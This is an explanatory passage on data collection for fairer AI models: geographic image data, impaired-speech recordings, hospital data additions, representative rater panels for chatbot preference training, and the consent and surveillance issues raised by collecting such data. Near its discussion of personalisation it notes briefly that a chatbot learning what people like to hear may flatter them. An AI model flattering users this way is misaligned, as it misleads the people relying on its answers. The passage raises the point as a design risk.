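A developer may not need new data from every country to close these gaps. In *Annotations on a Budget*, Ignat, Bai and colleagues (2024) worked out which countries most need new labelled images and which could borrow images from countries where the same things look similar. They combined GeoDE and Dollar Street and grouped the images by topic (an object or activity) and country, such as toothbrushes in Malawi.

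They used three existing models to turn each picture into a list of numbers, then averaged the lists for each pair. They compared each average with the average for the same topic in ImageNet and LAION, two large web collections. They listed a pair as a priority for new labelling if its similarity fell below a set threshold for all three models. This applied to 422 of 1,501 pairs, so a developer could cut the labelling budget to less than a third.

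The real saving may be smaller, because Ignat and colleagues had already excluded 3,329 pairs with fewer than ten pictures each, which they say also need more data. Adding these to the 422 gives 3,751 of 4,830 pairs, or 78%. The method also measures how different the pictures look, not how often a model gets them wrong. Two identical toothbrushes can count as different because one is in a plastic holder and the other is tied to a tree.

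The same calculation identifies countries that could use each other's data. On average, pictures from Argentina looked most like those from other countries, so they should be useful in more places. Pictures from Burundi looked least like the others. Similarity also depended on the topic, with hats looking much the same everywhere and religious buildings varying most.

Across all countries, geographic distance had almost no correlation with how similar the pictures looked. Pictures from Tunisia looked more like those from Bolivia, almost 10,000 kilometres away, than like those from Austria. Ignat and colleagues suggest that income, climate and history may matter more. A developer who fills gaps in one country's data with pictures from a neighbouring country could therefore end up with a poor match.

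To test borrowing, they chose a country at random for each topic and trained a model to recognise the topics. The model was 91.1% accurate when all its training pictures came from the chosen countries. They then replaced between 10% and 100% of these pictures with pictures from similar countries, dissimilar countries or the web collections.

Pictures from similar countries worked best, and their advantage grew as the researchers replaced more of the original data. When they replaced 50% to 90% of the pictures, substitutes from dissimilar countries or web collections could give worse results than adding no substitutes. Borrowing pictures from elsewhere is therefore a reasonable way to save money, but only after the developer has collected enough local pictures to find a good match.

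### Recording people with speech disabilities

Some groups have no close match in existing data. Speech recognisers work badly for many people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually weakens the muscles. The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois, has recruited people with such conditions with help from patient organisations. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used about 415 hours of the project's recordings from 524 people.

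Neither the 50 speakers nor the sentences in the final test appeared in the training data. OpenAI's Whisper recogniser, with no further training, had a word error rate of 17.8%. The winning team reduced this to 8.1% with a different recogniser and several other technical changes, so the improvement was not due to the new data alone. Ten of the 22 teams did not beat the unmodified Whisper, although they had the same recordings.

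People with Parkinson's disease supplied 73% of the training speech, but recognition improved more for people with ALS. The five best systems averaged a word error rate of 10.1% on speakers with Parkinson's disease, compared with 17.1% for Whisper. On speakers with ALS, they averaged 7.4%, compared with Whisper's 16.9%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the ALS speakers in the test may have varied less from one another. The Parkinson's recordings may also have helped the systems with ALS speech.

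A later experiment isolates the effect of the recordings better because it compares the same recogniser before and after training on them. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, trained the recogniser on about 950 hours of recordings from more than 1,100 people in the project. For 41 new speakers, the character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words, fell from 12.2% to 6.1%.

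As with GeoDE, part of this gain came from the similarity between the test and the training data. The project asks many people to say the same sentences, so a new speaker may say something the recogniser has already learned from others. In a larger comparison with 124 new speakers, errors fell by 84% on familiar sentences, from 16.2% to 2.6%, and by 35% on new sentences, from 9.9% to 6.4%. The 35% reduction is a better guide to everyday use, although short commands such as "turn on the light" may be common in both the training data and everyday use.

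The table gives the results on new sentences. Nguyen and colleagues grouped speakers by Whisper's error rate on their speech, which is not a medical measure of severity.

| Whisper's error rate for the speaker | Speakers | Error before training | Error after training | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5% to 15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15% to 30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
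| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

Collecting targeted data improved the speech recogniser most where it had been least accurate. The recogniser still got almost a third of the letters wrong for the speakers with the highest error rates.

### Labels that mean different things

More data won't fix an error if the model applies a word to different things than the people who label the data do. GeoDE's organisers received too few pictures of stoves until they explained that a stove meant any electric, gas or induction cooking surface. In Dollar Street, the label "refrigerator" includes clay pots and cooler boxes, and "bed" includes straw mats.

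Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, used AI models to name the object in each Dollar Street picture and compared the name with the original label. On average, 38% of the pictures under a label did not match it. This figure depends on the models' judgement, and they may misidentify unfamiliar objects. But some mismatches are clear, such as a picture of charcoal from Malawi labelled "toothpaste", because the household cleans its teeth with it, and one from Togo labelled "stove". Training a model on more pictures of charcoal would not teach it which label to use.

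The researchers used CLIP to find pictures from descriptions of what objects do, such as "an object that provides a place to sleep", instead of the objects' names. The gap between richer and poorer homes in the share of correct pictures found shrank by a median of 6 percentage points, without any new pictures or training. With SigLIP 2, a newer model, it shrank by 11 points.

Part of the income gap on Dollar Street therefore seems to come from its labels. But the new descriptions also lowered the overall share of correct pictures found. CLIP sometimes matched only a noun in the description, so a search for things that clean dishes returned dishes. Combining the object's name with its function worked better for poorer homes and only slightly worse for richer ones. Nwatu and colleagues' remedy is much cheaper than photographing more homes, but developers would have to write the descriptions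 carefully.

### Added sources that lower accuracy

Even correctly labelled data can make a model worse if it comes from a different setting. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied models that predict which intensive-care patients will die. A hospital that has used all its own records for training can add records from other hospitals, but those hospitals may treat different patients or record different things. The larger dataset then represents the hospital's own patients less well than its own records did.

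Researchers compared 12 American hospitals, measuring the chance that a model gave a higher risk score to a patient who died than to one who survived. Adding one other hospital's data raised this chance by as much as 8 percentage points in one example and lowered it by 1 point in another. At one hospital, the chance was 84.2% with the hospital's own data alone. It rose to 85.5% when the researchers added data from the three most similar hospitals, and fell to 82.6% when they added data from the three least similar ones instead.

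Researchers measured how similar two hospitals were by training a program to guess which one a record came from. They considered the hospitals more similar when the program guessed less accurately. This measure weakly predicted how well a model trained at one hospital would work at another. Comparing the hospitals' patients by age, sex and race did not predict it. The harm from adding data from dissimilar hospitals also depended on the model. At one hospital, a neural network improved slightly even with data from the three least similar hospitals.

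A model can also learn a misleading shortcut from an added source. Suppose pneumonia appears in 5% of one hospital's X-rays and 40% of another's, and the second hospital prints a small mark in the corner of each image. A model can lower its average error by treating the mark as a sign of pneumonia, but it will then raise more false alarms at the second hospital. *When More is Less* (2023) found that adding a second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of cases, even though the test patients came from that second hospital. The SONIC skin images, which are all benign, may have done harm in the same way.

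The effects on separate groups of patients are even harder to predict. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, began with 1,000 patients from each of 12 hospitals and added up to 1,000 more from another. Neither the number of patients added from an ethnic group, nor the rise in its share of the data, nor the similarity measure reliably predicted whether the model would improve for that group. At one hospital, adding data from any other hospital made the model more accurate for Black and white patients but almost always less accurate for patients in the "other" category.

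Adding patients from the same hospital usually helped, but sometimes even that lowered a group's accuracy. Some of these results may be due to chance, because each test used only 400 patients. A group that made up 5% of them would have 20 patients, so one patient would change its accuracy by five percentage points. The experiments give good reason to test each new data source on every group, but they are weak evidence that more data from a group is generally useless.

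### Tasks that are harder for one group

One group's error can stay higher even if every group has plenty of good data. Rolf and colleagues' formula represents this as a higher floor, δ, for that group. For example, some people's speech may leave out sounds that distinguish one word from another, so even their relatives have to guess from context. The speakers whom Whisper transcribed least accurately may have a higher floor, but Nguyen and colleagues' results don't prove it, because more recordings might still improve the recogniser.

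Accuracy can also differ between groups because an outcome is more common in one than in another. At one of the hospitals that Shen and colleagues studied, 1.9% of patients died, compared with 5% to 10% at others. A program that always predicted survival would be right 98.1% of the time at the first hospital and 90% of the time at a hospital where 10% died. That eight-point gap would come from the difference in death rates, not from having too little data from the second hospital.

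Tan and colleagues found that the model was less accurate for groups of patients in which the predicted rate of an outcome differed most from the actual rate. A developer can correct this mismatch with calibration, which adjusts a finished model's estimates so that, for example, about 20 of every 100 patients with an estimated risk of 20% have the outcome. Combining calibration with extra data worked better than extra data alone.

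When a task is harder for a group, better information about each case may help more than additional cases. A hospital could add a blood test to its records, or a speech recogniser could learn from its user's own voice. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the error on new sentences was 5.0% for people whose other recordings were in the training data and 6.4% for people with no recordings in it. The two sets of people may have differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that personal recordings help.

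### How to recognise a shortage of data

A developer can often tell a shortage of data from these other problems by checking whether the group's learning curve is still falling. This requires no new training data:

1. Set aside test examples from people in the group who are not in the training data, preferably from a different collection.
2. Train the model on a quarter, half and all of the group's remaining examples, while keeping the other groups' data the same.
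3. Repeat the training with different random selections, and compare the average error at each size.

In an invented example, a speech recogniser is trained on 4,000 recordings in each of two languages and has a 20% error rate in both. With *m* recordings, the error rate is 1,265/√*m* per cent in the first language and 18 + 126.5/√*m* per cent in the second, so the second cannot fall below 18%.

| Recordings in the language | Error in the first language | Error in the second language |
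|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 22.0% |
| 2,000 | 28.3% | 20.8% |
| 4,000 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 8,000 (predicted) | 14.1% | 19.4% |

Another 4,000 recordings would lower the error by 5.9 percentage points in the first language and by 0.6 in the second, a difference the developer could not predict from the present error rates. If each recording cost $4, each point of improvement would cost about $2,700 in the first language and $27,000 in the second.

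Real curves are noisier. With 400 test recordings, the margin of error around an error rate of 20% is about four points either way, so the developer could detect the steep curve but not the gentle one. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026) plots such a curve, with margins of error, for one person with impaired speech who recorded 92 hours at home. Few projects have that much speech from one person, but even a curve with three points is more informative than a single measurement.

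A flat curve means only that more data of the same kind won't help much. If all the recordings come from one village, the curve may flatten even though recordings from the next village could still improve the model a lot. The developer should therefore build the smaller training sets used to plot the curve by picking speakers at random and including all of each speaker's recordings, and should also try adding a small batch from somewhere new. The curve can also be flat because the model is too small, or because it has been trained on too little of a language to start learning it.

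If a new batch and a larger model don't help either, the developer can check for the other causes:

| Possible cause | Check | Remedy if the check confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels mean different things | Ask people from the group to relabel 100 of the model's mistakes | Rewrite the labels |
| An added source does harm | Leave out one source at a time and retrain | Drop the source or use less of it |
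| Outcomes are more common in one group | Compare the predicted and actual rates for each group | Calibrate the model |
| The task is harder for the group | Ask people who know the group well to do the task from the same information | Collect more information about each case |

A group can have several of these problems at once. If listeners from a language community can easily understand recordings that the model gets wrong, the recordings contain enough information and the task itself is not the obstacle. If the listeners can't understand the recordings either, the developer should try better microphones before paying for another thousand hours of audio.

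## Choosing the people whose judgements train a chatbot

A chatbot often has no single right answer to learn from, whereas a speech recogniser does, because listeners who know a language can usually agree on what a speaker said. If a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, some people would want the reply to mention faith and others would want it to leave religion out. Developers settle many such questions by asking people which answers they prefer, so a chatbot's behaviour depends partly on whom they ask.

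### From ratings to behaviour

A newly trained language model can continue almost any text, but it has no settled habit of answering helpfully. To give it one, developers collect human feedback data, which consists of people's ratings or comparisons of its answers:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. A person, called a rater, chooses the best one.
3. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much raters would like an answer.
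4. The chatbot writes more answers, and training makes those with high predicted scores more likely.

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward models can pick up unintended biases as they learn from millions of judgements. A common alternative, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on comparisons between responses.

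Training can turn a modest majority among raters into nearly uniform behaviour. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and 60% of raters prefer the first. Under idealised assumptions, direct preference optimisation makes the model's odds of giving the first answer equal to the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β, where β sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. The raters' odds are 60/40, or 1.5. If β is 0.1, the model's odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so it gives the first answer 98% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this preference collapse. If the raters were unrepresentative and only 45% of users prefer the first answer, the chatbot will almost always give the less popular one.

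Raters are often unrepresentative. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, cite research showing that online crowd workers tend to be younger and better educated than other people and to have lower incomes. These differences distort the training data only if they are related to what people prefer.

### PRISM and HUMAINE

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded who their raters were as well as what they liked. In late 2023 they used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They matched their British and American samples to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and set quotas for 33 other countries so that no region would dominate. Participants talked to 21 language models about their values, about controversial subjects or about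 anything they liked, and rated the answers on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect".

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One of Mistral's models ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings.

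Kirk and colleagues then let different samples choose one model for everybody. Large representative samples mostly made better choices than small samples or samples of only men. But 100 white Americans chose models that suited the American participants as a whole better than the models chosen by a representative sample of 100 Americans, although non-white participants were worse off. No model was the American participants' first choice more than 45% of the time, even though each participant compared at most four at once. All the participants used English, and they were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

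HUMAINE, a larger project from Prolific, suggests that people's preferences between models vary more with age than with politics or ethnicity. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare 28 models, with quotas for 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. A Mistral model came first among Americans under 35 and tenth among Britons aged 55 or over. Prolific sells access to samples like these, so it has an interest in showing that they matter.

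Ratings don't differ between demographic groups in every task. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the better of two actions in a series of scenarios, and their choices were consistent across the groups the researchers recorded. A developer can use a pilot sample to check which traits predict ratings before paying for a sample balanced on those traits.

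### Giving raters different answers to choose from

Even a perfectly balanced group of raters cannot choose an answer they aren't shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a Meta project, measured how often this happens. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that the researchers had selected to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning, and personal freedom or security.

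People within every country differed widely in their preferences, but nearly all the English answers from the study's 21 language models favoured secular reasoning and personal freedom, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four separate answers to the same request, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Zhang and colleagues raised this to 60% by asking a model to write all four together and make them represent diverse values. They call the method negatively-correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

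They also tested whether models could learn from the more varied answers. Models trained on PRISM's original answers barely moved towards any of the four values. Models trained on the varied answers expressed whichever value the researchers had chosen better than the same models before training about 70% to 90% of the time. An AI judge picked the preferred answers and graded the results, so the experiment shows the effect of varying the answers, not of choosing different raters.

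The team used the method to collect Community Alignment, an open dataset of real people's choices in the same five countries. The table compares it with PRISM and with an earlier Anthropic dataset of helpful and harmless answers.

| | Anthropic, 2022 | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
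| Raters in demographically balanced samples | None | 473 | 2,215 |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |

At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts in the Community Alignment dataset, so a developer can see where raters disagree. Most preference datasets have only one rater per prompt, so a developer can't tell a real disagreement from a careless click.

### Public input on the rules

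AI companies have also asked the public for rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how a representative sample of American adults supplied rules for a chatbot. The researchers trained one model on the public's rules and another on the rules Anthropic used for Claude.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, who ranked answers to contentious requests. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual content and conspiracy theories. The company adopted some of the resulting proposals and rejected or postponed others. Participants had to read English, and OpenAI chose the requests they saw, so their influence was limited to fairly narrow questions.

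The same participants also wrote and rated criteria for good answers, and OpenAI released these criteria in January 2026. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. The full version has about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests, and some of the criteria conflict. For example, on a question about universal basic income, some people wanted arguments on both sides and others wanted a clear verdict. The core version keeps up to four compatible criteria per request, chosen mainly for their high average ratings.

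In a follow-up study, 982 people, including 297 new participants, ranked new answers. They preferred the answer that better met the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among the participants. A developer who trains on the core version will therefore lose much of the disagreement that the full version records.

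### Weighting the raters

Recruiting a balanced group is not always possible, and survey researchers have long corrected unbalanced samples with weights. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, recommend four steps for training data:

1. Use social science research to identify traits that affect both who becomes a rater and how they rate.
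2. Ask raters about those traits, and find the population figures in a census or a good survey.
3. Calculate weights in the usual way, from each group's population share and its share of the raters.
4. Use the weights in training.

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are under 40, but 80 of its 100 raters are. A user asks whether to lend money to an unreliable brother, and the raters choose between a blunt answer and a gentle one.

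| Age group | Raters | Prefer blunt | Prefer gentle | Weight per rater | Weighted blunt | Weighted gentle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 80 | 56 | 24 | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 | 35 | 15 |
| 40 and over | 20 | 2 | 18 | 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 | 5 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 58 | 42 | | 40 | 60 |

Weighting the ratings changes the majority preference from the blunt answer to the gentle one. Under the formula for direct preference optimisation with β at 0.1, a chatbot trained on the unweighted ratings would give the blunt answer 96% of the time, while one trained on the weighted ratings would give the gentle answer 98% of the time.

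Weighting makes the result less precise. Under Harding and colleagues' penalty for mismatch, these 100 raters have an effective sample size of 64. Weighting also rarely works within a single example. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter report that large labelling projects typically use about three raters per example. If 80% of raters are under 40, about half of all examples will have no older rater to weight more heavily. The developer therefore has to apply the weights across the whole training set, where the model can learn older people's preferences from other, similar examples.

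Eckman and Ma's method, PAIR, applies the weights by copying labels. If two groups are equally common in the population but a tweet has six labels from one and three from the other, the program includes the second group's labels twice. The researchers tested this on 3,000 tweets with two invented types of labeller, one quicker to see offence than the other. Models trained on unbalanced labels made worse estimates of how many people would find a tweet offensive, and copying removed nearly all of the added error. Accuracy on a simple yes-or-no judgement barely changed, because that judgement changes only when the estimate crosses the halfway point. For hate speech, which was rarer, copying helped only on tweets that people disagreed about.

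### A panel of 145 against a pool of 1,394

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested weighting on chatbots. They used sortition, the kind of lottery that selects members of a citizens' assembly, to draw 145 PRISM raters who together resembled American adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. They trained one model on the panel's 5,737 comparisons and another on all 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters. They trained a third on all the comparisons but weighted each rater by their chance of being drawn for such a panel.

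The models then answered 3,000 questions based on the 75 rules from the American public, and an AI judge ranked the answers by how well they followed the rules. The panel's model, trained on a tenth of the data, beat the model trained on everyone's unweighted comparisons 61.8% of the time. The weighted model beat the unweighted one only 52.0% of the time.

The difference between 61.8% and 52.0% is puzzling, because Sana and colleagues prove that weighting everyone gives, on average, the same training objective as drawing a panel. The researchers trained on only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. They also gave every model the same number of training steps, so the panel's model was trained on each of its comparisons about 20 times, and the others on theirs twice. Training the panel's model for fewer steps did not change the order of the results, which makes the repetition a less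 likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

The 52.0% is therefore probably a better guide to the effect of demographic balance alone, although that version also differed by giving prolific raters no extra influence. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were recruited in the United States. A panel can match American demographics without many Americans on it, and a 60-year-old British Catholic may want different things from a 60-year-old American Catholic.

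### What weighting cannot repair

A group with no raters can't be weighted, because its weight would be its population share divided by zero. A developer can merge the group with another, but that assumes the two groups agree.

A group with very few raters is almost as hard to handle. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's 500 million users speak a certain language, but only three of its 1,000 raters do. Each of the three gets a weight of 33 and stands for nearly 17 million people. If one of them misunderstands the instructions, a third of the group's influence comes from mistaken judgements. The weights also reduce the effective sample size of the whole set from 1,000 to about 240.

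A random sample of 1,000 people can describe a country of millions fairly well, but a developer who wants to know about particular groups needs enough people from each one. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans on their hopes and fears about AI, using quotas and census weights. The margin of error was 0.6 percentage points for the whole country but 9.1 points for Wyoming.

Weights also cannot correct for traits that the developer doesn't record. Crowd workers spend more time at home and alone than other people, according to research that Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter cite, and weighting them by age won't correct for that difference. Some workers also give false information about themselves.

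The wording of the task also affects the labels. In an experiment that Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter describe, the share marked offensive ranged from 52% to 59% across five screen designs. A developer who spends the whole budget on balancing raters instead of testing the instructions could easily miss a distortion of this size.

### What different kinds of feedback cost

PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes, or £10.50 per person. The total for 1,500 people was about £15,750, or 58 pence per comparison, not counting Prolific's fees and the researchers' time. Community Alignment paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. If its raters worked at the same pace as PRISM's, their total pay was between about $420,000 and $1.4 million.

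A balanced panel doesn't have to cost more per hour than ordinary crowd workers. HUMAINE paid £9 an hour, the same as PRISM, even though it set quotas for 22 groups. The extra expense comes from screening people and waiting for those from scarce groups to sign up. In the example with the brother, unbalanced ratings are worth 64% as much as balanced ones, so the developer should be willing to pay up to 56% more for each balanced rating. With only three raters from a group that makes up 10% of users, balanced ratings would be worth more than four times as much as unbalanced ones.

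Existing users give free feedback when they click a thumbs-up button or vote on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, but they are a self-selected group. In Anthropic's survey, the 6% of Americans who used AI every day for both work and personal life were disproportionately young, male, urban and college-educated. ChatGPT's users are more varied but still include few older people. Collecting more clicks does not correct the imbalance, and weighting the feedback is difficult because the developer usually doesn't know who clicked.

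Free signals are still useful for finding errors that nearly everyone would dislike, such as broken code. The developer can also use them to find requests that divide users, and take those to a paid panel.

AI can make a paid panel go further by predicting most of the ratings. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, let one model guess each person's choices and used others to estimate where its guesses were wrong. Their program then decides which comparison a human should label next:

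value of asking ≈ expected error removed × priority of the person × (*U* + 0.5)^(−6)

Here *U* is how accurately the training data represents the person so far, with a maximum of 1. All else being equal, someone with a *U* of 0.7 counts two and a half times as much as someone with a *U* of 0.9. The program is a greedy algorithm, like Cai and colleagues'.

Models trained on true labels for 20% of the comparisons and AI guesses for the rest recovered 75% to 86% of the accuracy lost by using AI guesses alone. The test used simulated people with artificial preferences. Real people may be harder to predict, particularly those whose views rarely appear online.

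### Majorities and the people they outvote

A representative sample does not protect people who are outnumbered. If 70% of users want a secular reply to a message about grief and 30% want a religious one, a perfect sample will reproduce that split, but training on it will produce a chatbot that almost always gives the secular reply. A majority can also be a poor judge of harm. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter give the example of anti-gay tweets that a straight majority might rate as safe.

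Part of the problem is that comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how strongly. Suppose 70% of people would rate one answer 80 out of 100 and another 75, while the other 30% would rate them 10 and 70. The first answer wins the comparison, but the second has the higher average rating, at 73.5 against 59. Collecting ratings as PRISM did would reveal this, although two people who like an answer equally may give it different ratings.

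The developer could also combine the ratings differently. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists options such as giving every group equal weight or maximising the welfare of the worst-off group, and notes that each reflects different moral priorities. The second protects minorities best, but it could let a very small group that dislikes nearly everything determine the answers for everyone else.

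Instead of training one model on a compromise between all raters, a developer can sort them into groups and train a reward model for each. OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. Local versions work well when people in a place need the same thing, but less well for values. Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement within all five countries they studied, so a national chatbot would still conflict with the values of many citizens. Splitting the raters also leaves each model with fewer ratings to learn from.

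Personalisation goes further by adapting the chatbot to each user. Few people supply enough ratings to train a model of their own, so *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes each person as a mixture of a few shared tastes and uses the resulting personal reward models as a jury. If one taste is for brevity and another for warmth, the program only has to learn how much of each a person wants. Datasets with many ratings per person, such as Community Alignment, are the most useful for this. New users still get the default behaviour, and a chatbot that learns what people like to hear may flatter them.

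A third reply is to vary the chatbot's answers deliberately, so that together they reflect the range of people's views. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) objects that no user sees all the answers together. Suppose 30% of grieving people want a religious answer and the rest want a secular one. If the chatbot gave religious answers to a random 30%, only 58% of people would get the kind they wanted, compared with 70% if every answer were secular. Putting both views in one answer suits a question about tax policy better than a message about a death, where the chatbot could ask whether the person would like a religious answer.

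Personal settings can resolve many disagreements about tone and style, and for these a developer needs varied raters more than a sample that matches its users exactly. Rules about what a chatbot should refuse to do for anyone, such as writing targeted political propaganda, can't be left to personal settings because they also affect people who never use the chatbot. The developer has to choose one policy for everyone, and a representative panel is a better source of advice on it than the users who choose to give feedback. The panel should also hear from the people the rule is meant to protect, even if they would be outvoted.

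## Consent, law and the burden on the people sampled

People who supply ratings, recordings or photographs to improve a model give up time and some privacy, and they gain little if they never use the product. Over-sampling a small group increases this burden on its members.

Suppose a developer needs 1,000 hours of speech in each of two languages and, like Project Vaani, limits each speaker to 15 minutes. The developer then has to recruit 4,000 speakers of each language. That is one in 2,500 speakers if the language has ten million, but two in five if it has 10,000, including many who would rather not take part.

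Members of small groups are also easier to identify. If the developer groups the 10,000 speakers by five age bands, two genders and 20 villages, there are 200 combinations, with an average of 50 people in each. Recording which of 50 occupations each speaker has reduces that average to one. Deleting the names would then protect hardly anyone, because a neighbour could work out who is speaking from the same details the developer uses to check its quotas.

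### Google's face scans and IBM's Flickr photographs

In July 2019, ZDNet and Android Police reported that Google employees were offering people on the street $5 gift cards for face scans, according to Vice's *Google is investigating why it trained facial recognition on dark-skinned homeless people*. In early October, the New York Daily News published accounts from people who had collected scans for Randstad, a recruitment firm working for Google.

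Google was trying to fix the high error rates of face recognition on darker skin. The company said the new scans would make face unlock on its Pixel 4 phone as fair as possible (Kahn, 2019, *Why Did Google Offer Black People $5 to Harvest Their Faces?*).

Randstad's workers asked people to complete a demographic survey and play a "selfie game", with tasks such as following a dot on a phone screen. The phone recorded their faces while they played. Many later said they had not known that the legal text they signed allowed this use of their images. According to Mic's *The questionable way Google tried to fix facial recognition's racial blind spot*, several people familiar with the project said that Randstad told workers to conceal the recording and even to lie.

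The reports disagree about who decided to approach homeless people. Kahn writes that, according to some workers, Google managers gave the order because homeless people were unlikely to understand the agreement or talk to the media. But according to The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People*, a person who described the order in Atlanta said no Google manager was present when Randstad gave it. Mic reports that Google managers joined conference calls and were involved in the instruction to seek darker skin tones. Google suspended the project and said it was investigating whether Randstad had broken its rules on consent.

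A recruiter under pressure to fill a quota has a reason to rush the explanation. In an invented example, a recruiter earns $20 an hour, a quick pitch takes six minutes, and half the people who hear it agree. Each participant costs $4 in recruiter time plus a $5 gift card, for a total of $9. If a full explanation takes 12 minutes and only a quarter of people agree, the recruiter's time costs $16 per participant and the total rises to $21. Honest recruitment may also make the sample less representative, because people who distrust the company are the most likely to refuse.

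Earlier in 2019, IBM avoided the cost of recruitment when it compiled Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million pictures that it meant to give to academic researchers. Kahn reports that IBM copied the images from the photo-sharing site Flickr and other public websites without seeking consent from anyone pictured. A photographer who lets others copy a picture cannot consent for the person in it. The people in IBM's dataset therefore had no chance to refuse, ask for payment or find out what researchers would do with their faces.

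### Better recognition and surveillance

Collecting data can harm a group even if everyone recorded has given proper consent, because a model that recognises the group better also makes its members easier to track.

Suppose police cameras scan 10,000 members of a minority each day, 100 of whom are on a watch list. At first, the model misses 40% of the people on the list and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. After the developer collects more faces from the minority, the model misses 5% and wrongly flags 0.1%.

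| Each day | Before the new data | After the new data |
|---|---|---|
| People on the list whom the model finds | 60 | 95 |
| Other people whom it wrongly flags | 99 | 10 |

The new data spares 89 bystanders a day but exposes 35 more people who are on the list. Both changes are good if the list contains murder suspects, but the second is harmful if it contains the organisers of peaceful protests. Refusing to take part in the collection would not have protected a protester, because the model would have learned from other members of the minority. Individual consent therefore can't settle whether the collection is acceptable.

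Speech data raises the same problem. A government cannot easily search millions of phone calls in a language that no speech recogniser handles, and a good open dataset would remove that obstacle.

One reply is that police may use an inaccurate model anyway, and the group then suffers more wrongful stops. A determined government may also have its own data, such as photographs from identity cards. Leaving a group out of the training data also harms it in other ways. The Associated Press reports that the Gates Foundation warned that if a pregnant Malawian woman says her "water has broken", a model could mistranslate this as saying that she had "thrown away water".

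Whether the objection succeeds depends mostly on what the data is for and who can obtain it. It is strongest for data that helps identify people in places where the law barely restrains the police. It is weaker for a feature such as Google's, which checks whether a face belongs to the phone's owner. But the same images could help train a surveillance system, so the developer would have to forbid other uses and keep the images away from anyone likely to ignore the ban.

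### Pay and the right to withdraw

Paying the people recorded more is one way to share the benefits with them, and it often adds less to the total cost than expected. At AfriVoices-KE, doubling speakers' pay would have raised the cost of a usable hour by at most a fifth. Pay doesn't make up for poor consent, however. A second contractor told the Daily News that workers in California had to look for homeless people and students because the $5 gift cards would probably attract them. Someone without money might have found a larger payment even harder to refuse.

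Consent means more if people can change their minds, as participants in Sony's FHIBE collection can. European data protection law lets anyone withdraw consent, though this doesn't make earlier uses of the data unlawful. To honor withdrawals, the developer has to keep a record of which recording belongs to whom, which creates a privacy risk. It could instead give each person a random code and store no names, but then someone who loses the code can't withdraw.

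Replacing withdrawn data is usually cheap. If 3% of people withdraw and their replacements cost the same, the budget rises by about 3%. Withdrawals matter most in scarce groups, where one person may have supplied a large part of the data. Faulty paperwork can cost more than withdrawals. At the average vendor price, the images Sony rejected over consent or copyright forms cost about $63,000, or $6 for each image it released.

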